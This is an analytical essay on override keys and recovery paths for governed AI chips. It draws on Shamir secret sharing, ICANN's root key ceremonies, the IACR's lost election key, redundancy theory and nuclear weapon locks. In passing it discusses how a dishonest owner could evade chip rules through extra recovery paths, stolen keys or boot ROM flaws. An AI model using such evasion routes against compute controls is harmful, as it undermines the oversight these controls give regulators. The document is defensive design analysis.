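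A better protection is to limit what each key can do, as with the spare repair authorizations. A BitLocker recovery key opens the whole disk. If a governed chip's key only allowed current firmware to be installed, an owner who stole all 100,000 keys could not use them to escape a rule. The issuer could then accept the risk of connecting the store of these keys to the network and delivering them automatically. Any key that lifted a rule could stay offline in a separate store, since a delay of several days in delivering it would do less harm.

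## Override keys shared among custodians: the DNS root and the IACR election

A key that could lift the rules on every governed chip would be dangerous in one person's hands, and useless if that person lost it. k-of-n approval, in which any k of n custodians can unlock the chips together, can reduce both risks. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, has guarded the DNS root key this way since 2010. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of cryptographers, divided the key for its 2025 election among three people and required all three to take part. One of them lost their share, and the IACR had to throw out the election.

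### Splitting a key or collecting signatures

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only if at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution instead uses geometry, where it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. Each custodian receives one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can redraw the line and find its height at x = 0, which is 7. One custodian alone cannot, because lines through a single point can have any height at x = 0. For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, and for a threshold of k, a polynomial of degree k −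 1. The full scheme keeps only the remainders after dividing by a prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with k − 1 shares.

The dealer can later issue new shares of the same secret by drawing a different curve with the same height at x = 0. A thief cannot combine shares from different issues. Reissuing shares would suit the embedded off-switch, whose public key is part of the circuit, because custodians could join or leave without any change to the chip. But custodians would have to destroy their old shares, since any k shares from an old issue still reveal the key.

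The weakness of this scheme is that the whole key exists in one place when the dealer splits it and again whenever the custodians use it. In Shamir's example, a company's cheque-signing machine reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. If someone had tampered with the machine, it could keep a copy.

With separate signatures, there is never a single whole key. Each custodian makes a private key, and the chip stores all n public keys and counts the valid signatures, as in FlexHEG. The signatures also show which custodians approved the unlock, but replacing a custodian means changing the list of keys on every chip. Cryptographers have also developed methods that let custodians sign or decrypt jointly from their shares without assembling the key.

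### How ICANN guards the root key

The DNS root zone is the directory at the top of the internet's naming system. Computers use it to find out where to look up names that end in .com, .org and so on. DNSSEC, a security extension, adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. These signatures depend on the root key signing key, which signs the working keys that sign the root zone. Computers that check the signatures store the matching public key, much as a governed chip would store its regulator's.

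ICANN uses the private key only at ceremonies, normally four times a year. Staff follow a published script while a camera streams the event. The key stays inside hardware security modules, which ICANN keeps in safes at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

The 2010 design gives volunteers from outside ICANN two jobs. Each site has seven operators, each of whom keeps the physical key to a safe deposit box there that contains a smart card. Three of the seven cards are enough to activate a module. Another seven volunteers hold recovery shares, which are needed to restore an encrypted backup of the signing key. If ICANN lost the modules at both sites, five of these seven would have to bring their shares together.

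The operators and the holders of the recovery shares have different thresholds because they do different jobs. ICANN needs the operators every few months, and their cards are of little use to a thief who cannot get into the building. A higher threshold makes sense for the recovery shares because ICANN may never need them and their holders keep them outside the building.

### A broken safe and a pandemic

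On 11 February 2020, staff doing routine maintenance at El Segundo found that they could not open one of the safes. The next ceremony was due to start at 21:00 UTC the following day, according to *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020). Kim Davies runs IANA, the part of ICANN responsible for the root key.

IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said that the fault did not threaten the safe's contents and would not interrupt DNSSEC. IANA considered moving the ceremony to Culpeper, which has a complete replica of the facility, but chose to repair the safe. It planned to finish the repair on 14 February and hold the ceremony at 18:00 UTC the next day. Davies reported in *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* that the repair took longer than planned. By late on 15 February, workers had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock. Davies wrote in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled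 for 0000 UTC* (2020) that the ceremony would now start at midnight UTC or shortly after.

The delay lasted 75 hours. No custodian had lost a card or refused to take part, and a threshold of one would not have helped, because no one could reach the equipment without opening the safe. A chip override could fail in the same way if all its custodians had to use one room or one machine. A replica elsewhere removes that single point of failure only if enough custodians can get there.

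The delay did no harm because the February ceremony was preparing signatures for April to June. There were still about six weeks to spare.

The next ceremony was due at Culpeper on 23 April, during the first wave of COVID-19. Domain Incite (2020), a trade blog, reported that DNSSEC checks would start to fail in July without a successful ceremony. IANA kept the date but cut the agenda and the number of people in the room, as Davies announced in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020). It moved the ceremony to El Segundo, close to its staff. Four of the outside volunteers sent their deposit box keys to staff members, who stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020).

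The Register (2020) reported that ICANN had also considered drilling open three of the boxes. ICANN planned to prepare nine months of signatures instead of three, because nobody knew when a normal ceremony would be possible. Domain Incite calculated that the signatures would last until the end of March 2021.

The April arrangement satisfied the three-card rule, but only ICANN and its staff were in the room. The volunteers' main remaining power was to refuse to send their keys, and the option of drilling limited that power. An organisation that keeps the custodians' cards in its own building can get to the cards without the custodians' consent. The public script and the live stream would have made such access obvious, which may be enough to deter ICANN. Rival governments sharing a chip override would probably insist on keeping their own keys at home.

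### The election nobody could count

The IACR held its 2025 election for three directors and four officers through Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. The three members of the election committee also acted as trustees (IACR, 2025). Each trustee made a private key, and decrypting the result required a contribution from all three, which was meant to stop any two of them from reading individual votes or learning the result by themselves.

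Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees supplied their parts of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key, so nobody could decrypt the result. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* reports that IACR declared the election void and reran it with the same candidates from 21 November to 20 December. For the second vote, any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result, and there were written procedures for looking after the keys.

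heise online's *WTF* observed that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The new rule reversed that judgement, since two trustees could now read the votes without the third. Readers pointed this out under Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. One of them proposed 3-of-5 instead, which would have prevented any two trustees from colluding and still worked if two had lost their keys. IACR would have had to find two more trustees.

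Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, then IACR's president, replaced him. The presidency was one of the posts up for election. As in ICANN's case, the replacement available at short notice was an insider.

IACR lost about five weeks and could ask its members to vote again. If custodians lost too many shares of the override key for a chip with an embedded off-switch, the chip's owner would have no such second chance.

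### The chance of losing a shared key

Suppose that each custodian has a 5 per cent chance of losing their share and, independently, a 5 per cent chance of having it copied by a thief. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the key is lost unless all three custodians keep their shares. The chance that they all do is 0.95³, or 85.7 per cent, so the chance of losing the key is 14.3 per cent. A thief needs all three shares, and the chance of copying them all is 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent.

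| Rule | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |

Under a 3-of-3 rule, the key is nearly three times as likely to be lost as with a single holder. By moving to 2-of-3, IACR made loss about 20 times less likely and theft 58 times more likely, if the 5 per cent figures are right. Loss and theft are equally likely under 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 rules. Both rules follow Shamir's suggestion that n should be 2k − 1, which lets the group survive either k − 1 losses or k − 1 thefts.

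IACR could also have kept the 3-of-3 rule and asked each trustee to make a backup, much as Petrie advises for a regulator's signing key. If the two copies were equally exposed and independent, each trustee would have a 0.25 per cent chance of losing both and a 9.75 per cent chance of a thief copying at least one. For the whole key, the chance of loss would be 0.75 per cent and the chance of theft 0.09 per cent. This is about as safe against loss as 2-of-3 and eight times safer against theft, and two trustees could not recover the key by colluding. But a person who loses one copy may well lose the other, for example by wiping a laptop and then finding that the backup never worked.

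Shares also become less safe over time, and checking and replacing them every year protects the key better than adding a few custodians. If the 5 per cent figures are annual and nobody checks or replaces the shares, a 5-of-7 key has an almost 20 per cent chance of being lost within five years and a 0.8 per cent chance of being stolen. If the custodians check their shares and issue a new set every year, those chances fall to about 1.9 per cent and 0.003 per cent.

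### When custodians fail together

These calculations assume that custodians' problems are independent, but the pandemic affected many custodians at once. If each of a site's seven operators had an independent 5 per cent chance of being unable to travel to a ceremony, five or more would be absent about once in 166,000 ceremonies, or about once in 41,000 years at four ceremonies a year. ICANN had to plan for that many absences after ten years of ceremonies.

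A few shared risks can outweigh everything in the table. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an event that destroys at least three of seven shares at once, such as a fault in a smart card that every custodian uses. The chance of losing a 5-of-7 key rises from 0.38 to about 1.4 per cent. The effect on theft is much larger, since a 0.1 per cent chance that one event exposes five shares raises the overall chance of theft to about 0.1 per cent, more than 160 times the original figure.

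A government could cause such an event deliberately. If five of the seven custodians lived in one country, or worked for companies based there, a single court order might be enough to collect their shares. Seven custodians in seven countries, with devices from several manufacturers, are therefore much safer than seven colleagues with the same smart card, even with the same threshold. Custodians spread across countries would also be harder to gather.

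### The objection in *Keys Under Doormats*

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson, Schneier and 12 colleagues, 2015) argues against giving governments guaranteed access to encrypted data. It warns that an access system would add complexity, which would create new security flaws. The access keys would also be an attractive target, because anyone who stole them could read everything the government could. If one government had access, others would demand it too.

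Abelson and colleagues note that engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but that police wanted access too quickly for either to be practical.

ICANN's ceremonies support the distinction. A small group can guard a master key that it uses four times a year, on dates chosen months ahead, and nobody is known to have stolen the root key. Police forces would make many requests, at all hours, so their keys would have to be much easier to use.

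A chip override could resemble ICANN's key more than a police key. If new licences and signed firmware ended most lockdowns, the custodians might meet only once in several years. But they would probably be meeting in an emergency, with 100,000 chips idle and the owner pressing for a quick answer. If they responded by putting their keys on a network and approving requests automatically, Abelson and colleagues' objection would fully apply.

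The harm from a theft also differs. A stolen access key can expose messages sent years earlier, while a stolen override key helps only someone who has the chips. If the chips can receive a new public key, the custodians can limit the damage, but they could not undo a training run that had already finished.

In both the ICANN and IACR cases, the failure locked out the rightful users without giving anyone else access. The cases are only weak evidence that theft is rarer than loss, because a thief would try to stay hidden, whereas a cancelled ceremony or election is immediately public. They do show that Abelson and colleagues' emphasis on theft leaves out loss, a danger that matters just as much for governed chips.

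Sharing a key among custodians does not address their point about complexity. The Windows policy that unlocked tablets in 2016 had a genuine signature, and the fault was in what older boot managers accepted. Five careful custodians could also sign a badly designed override file.

### Custodians who distrust each other

Neither case tests whether rival governments could share a key. Both of ICANN's sites are in the United States, and IACR's trustees were colleagues. Shamir did consider groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but warned that giving each member a veto could paralyse the group.

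Suppose two rival blocs hold three shares each and a neutral organisation holds one. With a threshold of four, either bloc can unlock the chips if the neutral organisation agrees, so both blocs will try to influence it. With a threshold of five, neither bloc can unlock the chips without at least one share from the other, so either can block every unlock by refusing.

No choice of numbers avoids this, because a bloc that can be sure nobody will use the override without its participation has a veto by definition.

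Shamir's scheme can give some custodians more shares than others, so a state with many chips might receive three shares and a small state one. The larger holder would have three votes, but one fire could destroy all three shares if they were kept in the same building.

Other possible custodians have their own problems:

- The chip's maker understands the hardware but must obey the courts of its home country, so other governments might treat its share as belonging to that country.
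- An international body might be more neutral, but its members could argue over its decisions, and it would need secure premises and technical staff.
- The owner knows most about the emergency and has the strongest motive to exaggerate it. If the owner held one share under a 5-of-7 rule, it would need to persuade only four others.

Rival governments would probably prefer separate signatures to Shamir's scheme, because each could make its own key on its own equipment. Under Shamir's scheme, each would have to trust the dealer who made the split key and the machine that reassembled it.

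IACR accepted that Yung's loss of his key was an honest mistake. Rival governments might be less trusting. If one said during a crisis that it had lost its key, the others could not easily tell whether it was telling the truth, disguising a veto, or hiding a theft. Under a rule that required every signature, any of the three would block the override.

### How long it takes to gather k custodians

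When custodians have to meet, a k-of-n rule means waiting until the kth custodian arrives. Suppose seven custodians need 6, 10, 14, 20, 30, 48 and 72 hours to reach the site. The wait would be 14 hours under a 3-of-7 rule and 30 hours under a 5-of-7 rule. If the two nearest custodians were ill, the 5-of-7 rule would take 72 hours. With 100,000 locked chips, each extra day would lose 2.4 million chip-hours.

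Custodians who sign separately do not need to travel. Each can examine the request at home, sign it on an offline device and send the signature by any route that works. The delay then comes mostly from deciding whether to sign. Custodians who had agreed in advance what counts as an emergency and what evidence the owner must supply might finish within hours. Negotiating those conditions during the emergency could take weeks.

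ICANN avoids the problem by signing early, so even its 75-hour delay caused no interruption. Signing an override early would carry the same danger as issuing spare repair authorizations, because the owner could use it without asking the custodians. ICANN reasonably responded to the pandemic by signing nine months ahead, but an owner with nine months of unconditional licences could ignore the regulator for that long.

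The custodians would also need practice. ICANN opens its safes and uses its equipment at regular ceremonies, and staff found the broken lock during maintenance the day before one. IACR discovered its missing key only after the votes were in. A chip override might go unused for years, so its custodians could each sign a test message every three months, labeled so that every chip would reject it as an unlock command. These tests would reveal a lost key while the other custodians still had enough keys to replace it.

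## How many recovery paths a governed chip can have

The harm from a misused recovery path depends largely on how many devices one successful misuse unlocks and whether anyone can detect or repair the damage afterwards. In the table below, "rules" means the restrictions the device enforced before it locked, such as the encryption on a laptop's disk.

| Recovery path | Who or what decides that a request is valid | What one success frees | Can the maker patch a flaw after sale? | Does use leave a record? | Do the rules stay in force? |
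|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch (design only) | Fixed circuits holding the authorizer's public key | One chip, or every chip if someone steals the private key | No | Yes, if the authorizer logs its licences | Yes |
| FlexHEG lifetime extension (design only) | A quorum of signers | Every chip under the agreement | Yes, with enough signatures | Chips could report their firmware version | Yes, but they may be out of date |
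| Second firmware copy on Nvidia devices | The device's start-up code | One device | Yes, except in the boot ROM | On some servers, a verifier can read both versions | Yes, but they may be out of date |
| Tegra X1 and iPhone boot ROMs | The boot ROM | One device at a time, but the method works on every device with that ROM | No | Not reliably | No |
| Supermicro's BMC image check | The BMC's own firmware | One server at a time, possibly over the network | Yes, at the third attempt | Not reliably | Only if the chip checks its own firmware |
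| Microsoft, Nvidia and Chromebook tools | The device, which trusts the maker's signature | Every matching device | Partly, no, and unclear | No | Mostly not |
| BitLocker recovery key | The computer | One computer | Yes | It depends on the key store | Yes, the disk stays encrypted |
| ICANN's root key | Staff and custodians at a ceremony | Nothing directly, but the whole naming system relies on it | ICANN can replace the key | Yes, in public | Yes |

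Of these recovery paths, the tools that makers signed for engineers and repair shops are the worst. But a real chip would probably have several paths at once, and a dishonest owner could choose the weakest.

### Why each extra path adds risk

Petrie notes that an attacker normally has to succeed only once to defeat a computer system's defences. With the embedded off-switch, an attacker has to disable most of its thousands of security blocks. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of disabling each block and needed to disable ten, the chance of success would be about 0.1 per cent. Each extra block makes the chip more secure, provided that the same attack does not work on all of them.

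An owner needs only one working recovery path to unlock a chip, so each extra path makes it more likely that an honest owner can recover the chip, but also gives a dishonest owner another chance to find a flaw to exploit.

Suppose that each path has a 90 per cent chance of working after a mass lockdown and a 5 per cent chance, over the chip's life, of having a flaw or leak that lets someone unlock the whole fleet. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a governed chip. If the paths are independent, the chance that all n fail is 0.1ⁿ, and the chance that at least one is exploitable is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

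To compare the two dangers, suppose that a fleet stuck in lockdown is as bad as a fleet free of its rules. The expected harm is then the chance of a mass lockdown times the chance that every recovery path fails, plus the chance that a path is exploitable. The last two columns show this as a share of the harm from losing the whole fleet.

| Paths | Fleet stays locked after a mass lockdown | Someone can free the fleet | Expected loss if a mass lockdown is certain | Expected loss if its chance is 20% |
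|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| 2 | 1% | 9.8% | 10.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 14.3% | 14.4% | 14.3% |

No recovery path is best if the chance of a mass lockdown is below about 6 per cent, one path is best between about 6 and 53 per cent, and two are best above that. A third path is never worthwhile under these assumptions, because it prevents less than one percentage point of stranding and adds 4.5 points of exposure.

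The answer changes if the two losses are unequal. A regulator might consider a dangerous training run ten times as bad as a locked fleet, while an owner who runs critical services might consider the locked fleet ten times as bad. With a 20 per cent chance of a mass lockdown, the regulator would want no recovery paths and the owner would want two, even if they agreed on every probability.

The risk also grows with time, because a path is open to attack every day even if the owner never needs it. If the 5 per cent risk applied to each year instead of the chip's whole life, a single path would have a 23 per cent chance of becoming exploitable within five years. With two paths, the chance that at least one of them became exploitable would be 40 per cent.

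### Three channels with one verifier

Recovery paths are rarely independent. A chip might receive firmware from the BMC, the main processor or a cable, but use the same signature check each time. Suppose this shared check has a 5 per cent chance of an exploitable flaw, and the code that receives messages on each channel adds a separate 0.5 per cent chance. The chance that someone can unlock the fleet through a flaw is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.995³, or 6.4 per cent. Three independent paths, each with a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, would give 14.3 per cent.

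The drawback of sharing a verifier is that a fault in it blocks every channel. If the verifier works 98 per cent of the time and each channel about 92 per cent, one channel and the verifier together work about 90 per cent of the time. Adding channels helps at first, but the chance of stranding the chip can't fall below 2 per cent however many there are.

| Design | Fleet stays locked after a mass lockdown | Someone can free the fleet |
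|---|---|---|
| One channel, one verifier | 10% | 5.5% |
| Two channels, one verifier | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Three channels, one verifier | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| Three separate verifiers, any one of which can unlock the chip | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Three separate verifiers, two of which must agree | 2.8% | 0.7% |

If the losses are equal and the chance of a mass lockdown is 20 per cent, a second channel to the same verifier is worth having because it lowers the expected loss from 7.5 to 6.5 per cent. A second independent path is not worth having under the same assumptions.

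A designer should therefore count independent authorities instead of ports. An authority is anything that can approve an unlock by itself, such as a signing key or a separate piece of verification code. A satellite link and a USB socket that lead to the same check count as one authority. A debug port with its own key counts as another, even if nobody calls it a recovery path. So does a key that can authorise patches to the boot ROM. A chip with one official recovery mode could easily have four authorities.

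The shared part can fail in ways that have nothing to do with the channels. If the authorizer lost its signing key, every channel would still work but would have nothing valid to carry. A chip that had used up its fuses for recording licences would also reject a valid licence, whichever channel delivered it.

The last row of the table shows a way to reduce both risks. The chip has three verifiers with different code and keys, and unlocks only if two agree. Its maker could use the majority vote that Petrie and Aarne propose for processors from three manufacturers. Compared with a single verifier and three channels, the chance that someone can free the fleet falls to about a ninth, while the chance of stranding rises only slightly.

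The verifiers still share the circuit that counts their votes. If that circuit had a 0.5 per cent chance of an exploitable flaw, the total risk would rise from 0.7 to 1.2 per cent. But a circuit that only counts to two is much easier to test than one that verifies signatures. The verifiers would also have to be independent, which is difficult if their makers all use the same open-source code.

### Sagan's argument about redundancy

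After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned of three ways extra guards could make the facilities less secure.

Sagan describes common-mode error, in which a single fault disables every component. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his example of a jet whose engines sometimes fail by catching fire and destroying the others. Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures happen this way, that each engine has a 1 per cent chance of failing, which is deliberately high, and that the plane can fly on one engine. The plane would then crash 1 per cent of the time with one engine, 0.8 per cent with two and 1.2 per cent with three. According to Sagan, Boeing used a similar analysis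 when it gave its 777 two engines instead of three or more.

A new recovery path could do the same to a chip if a bug in its code stopped the boot ROM before the older paths could start. Each new authority also brings its own staff, which adds to the risk of insider threats. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that such threats were "ubiquitous" in organisations such as intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories.

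Another mechanism is social shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to do the work. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), by the design writer Norman, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down.

The maker, the regulator and a cloud company might all check a recovery image before signing it. If each independently caught 90 per cent of serious faults, all three would miss only 0.1 per cent. But if each relied on the others and caught only half, together they would miss 12.5 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent that one careful reviewer would miss alone. Giving each signer a different part of the test would make them less likely to rely on one another.

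Sagan's third mechanism, overcompensation, is taking more risks because a backup exists. Sagan argues that this contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal from working, but approved the launch partly because there was a second seal behind it, which the cold also affected.

The maker of a governed chip might likewise test updates less thoroughly once it had a good way to recover from bad ones. If adding a second path raised the chance of a mass lockdown from 20 to 60 per cent, the overall chance of a stranded fleet would still fall, from 2 to 0.6 per cent. But mass lockdowns would be three times as likely, and each would leave chips idle and put pressure on the people who approve unlocks.

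Sagan's critics questioned how much these effects matter, not whether they happen. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that nobody had public data on their size. In Sagan's model of shirking, each new guard subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness to 85 per cent of its previous level, the force is much more effective than in Sagan's model and never collapses. Bunn also notes that a larger force can enforce a two-person rule, so that no guard is alone at a critical point. Verifiers can likewise check one another if two must agree.

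*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Common-mode error could make security fall as managers hired more guards, and shirking made the fall worse. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it left the system more vulnerable to a common-mode error. A simulation can show that these effects are possible, but not how common they are. At a panel recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said the exchange with Bunn had made both of them realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed.

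The path model has the same weakness, but a regulator could measure some of its inputs. Bunn recommends collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites. A regulator could hire people to attack each recovery path, and hold drills to find out how often the path works. The US military already treats its ability to deliver a nuclear order as testable. It estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid message and carry out every necessary step, according to Hayes (2026) in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

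### Nuclear weapons that disable themselves

Many US nuclear weapons have a coded lock called a permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a US Defense Department manual, describes the aim as allowing authorised use while preventing or delaying unauthorised use. The lock on a governed chip serves the same two purposes.

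Later nuclear weapon locks accept only a limited number of wrong codes. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists a four-digit type whose later version locks until someone resets it, and newer types with six or twelve digits. Stein and Feaver explain in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* that on the most advanced types, too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock permanently disables the weapon. The only recovery path is then to send it back for reassembly at the weapons plant, which the government controls.

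The limit on tries matters because the codes are short. A thief with ten tries would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code, but one with unlimited tries would eventually succeed.

A governed chip that accepts only signed messages gains almost nothing from a limit on invalid messages, because nobody can realistically guess a valid signature. The limit would also let an attacker who had taken over a data centre's BMCs permanently disable every chip by sending it enough invalid messages. This risk matters less for a nuclear weapon, because guards normally keep strangers away from it, and a disabled weapon is safer in a thief's hands than a working one.

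If staff unlocked a chip by typing in a short recovery code, the chip would need to limit wrong guesses, but it could do so with a delay instead of self-destruction. If the chip waited one second after the first wrong code and doubled the wait each time, 20 wrong codes would take about 12 days. A technician who mistyped the code twice would lose three seconds.

Permanent disablement makes more sense as a response to physical tampering. Chips may be less well guarded than the weapons, though. According to the Defense Department's manual, a US unit keeps custody of weapons intended for NATO allies until it receives a valid release order, so the lock supplements armed guards. A governed chip may have no guard except the owner's own staff, so its maker has more reason to want a strong tamper response. But the maker should also expect more false alarms, because there would be large numbers of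 chips in ordinary buildings.

### The case for no field override

A field override would lift a chip's rules at the data centre, without sending the chip back to a factory. Opponents of the override can still accept recovery paths that restore the current rules, which would deal with most failed updates and expired licences. The override would add another authority to handle the few remaining cases. In the path model, adding a second authority raises the chance from 5 to 9.8 per cent that someone can lift the rules across the fleet.

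If a chip has no override, nobody can be forced to use one. If an override exists, a court, a government or a blackmailer could pressure its custodians. The chip's owner could also stage or exaggerate an emergency, and the custodians would have to judge the claim from a distance. The owner would gain much less from such a deception if there were no override.

Going without may also be tolerable. If a mass lockdown disabled 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers and a secure workshop could restore 200 servers a day, the last server would return after about nine weeks, or 3.4 per cent of a five-year working life. If the chance of such a lockdown were 20 per cent, the average loss would be at most 0.7 per cent of the chips' working time. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate a 1 to 2 per cent increase in cost in typical circumstances, and 5 per cent to satisfy regulations.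 The average loss is below those figures, but an owner whose chips were locked would bear the whole loss at once, so owners would probably want insurance or a shared stock of spare chips.

### The case for having one

Restoring the current rules does not help if the rules are at fault. If a badly written ruleset blocked every job, and the parties who could replace it were deadlocked, each chip would be useless even though it was working as designed. A workshop could solve this only if it had the authority to install different rules. Nine weeks would also be far too long for a hospital or an electricity grid that depended on the chips, whatever the average cost.

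Another reason to provide an official override is that people tend to make their own if they don't have one. Norman calls this the dedicated worker problem. If security gets in the way of work, the most committed staff will defeat it, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. An engineer at a chip maker might keep an unrestricted test image for emergencies, with no expiry date and no record of who had copied it. An official override could be safer than several secret ones.

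The maker will in any case have keys that can act as an override, because it has to sign firmware and repair failed chips. Saying a chip has no override would be misleading if someone could sign new firmware that omits the rules. To make the claim true, the maker would need to divide the signing power too, or build the rules into circuits that nobody can change.

The best argument for an override is that the licence issuer might permanently disappear. If the chip released itself after, say, 90 days without a valid message, a dishonest owner could unplug the network and wait. The chip cannot distinguish an issuer that no longer exists from one whose messages are being blocked, so someone outside the data centre has to confirm that the issuer is gone. Custodians with separate keys are suited to this job.

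An override seems justified after the loss of the issuer or in a deadlock that threatens essential services, but not for ordinary firmware failures. If the custodians used it for routine repairs, the owner would have many more chances to slip in a false request, and the custodians would get used to approving requests.

### Testing the limits on an override

An override is less dangerous if it allows only a little computing. The table shows how much computing a dishonest owner could gain from 100,000 chips as the designer adds limits. The unit is one chip running at full speed for one hour.

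| Limits on the override | Computing gained |
|---|---|
| None, for one year | 876 million chip-hours |
| Expires after seven days | 16.8 million chip-hours |
| Also runs at a tenth of normal speed | 1.68 million chip-hours |
| Also covers at most 10,000 chips | 168,000 chip-hours |

A thief with the signing key could still authorise every chip, one at a time. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would help only if the batches were small. Petrie's main security goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. If one key covered 100,000 chips and had a 5 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance of missing that goal would be 5 per cent. With ten keys for 10,000 chips each, stored separately and each with the same 5 per cent chance of theft, the chance would rise to 40 per cent, because stealing any one key would be enough. With 100 keys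 for 1,000 chips each, a thief would need at least ten keys, and the chance would fall to about 3 per cent.

If an override can be used only once, its rules must define what counts as one use. An analysis in War on the Rocks describes how a US president might authorise a limited nuclear strike together with back-up plans. Launch crews would then have the unlock codes for selected further strikes without the president having to authenticate again. An override for a governed chip could similarly outlast its purpose if it covered "the emergency" instead of a specified job or a fixed number of clock cycles.

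A short expiry is useful only if renewal is difficult. A seven-day override that the same people can renew 52 times lets the owner ignore the rules for a year. The custodians who sign overrides could require more signatures for each renewal, so that three of the seven could approve the first week but five would have to approve the second. If the repair took a month, the owner would have to keep persuading the custodians that the emergency was real.

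Reduced performance could let a data centre keep its most urgent services running. Slowing each chip to a tenth of its speed makes a large training run take about ten times as long but does not prevent it, so this limit depends on the expiry date. Slowing the connections between chips would hinder large training runs more than customer services, because a training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a model that answers customers' questions may need only a few chips. The designer could slow both, in case an owner finds a way to train over slow connections.

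A public log makes misuse of an override key harder to hide, though it does not prevent it. The chip could refuse an override unless the message included a signed receipt from the log. A thief with only the override key would then have to record the unlock publicly. To keep it secret, the thief would also have to compromise the log. If the key and the log each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance of both being compromised would be 0.25 per cent.

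The log would also be another thing that could fail in an emergency. If the override worked 90 per cent of the time and depended on a log that worked 98 per cent of the time, the chance of failure would rise from 10 to about 12 per cent. An immediate public notice might also tell attackers that a data centre was in trouble. To avoid this, the log could publish only a hash at first and the details 30 days later. Reading the log would need to be someone's specific job, because the record would be useless if everyone left it to others.

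The override's time and speed limits restrict people who use it as its designers intended, but someone who took over the boot ROM could ignore an expiry date that existed only in firmware. The hardware that controls the AI cores and their connections should therefore enforce both limits itself, whichever path unlocked the chip.

If the limits reduced the harm from a successful attack to a tenth of the harm from a stranded fleet, a second independent path would be worthwhile in the path model once the chance of a mass lockdown exceeded about 5 per cent, instead of 53 per cent. A third path would still require a chance of about 50 per cent.
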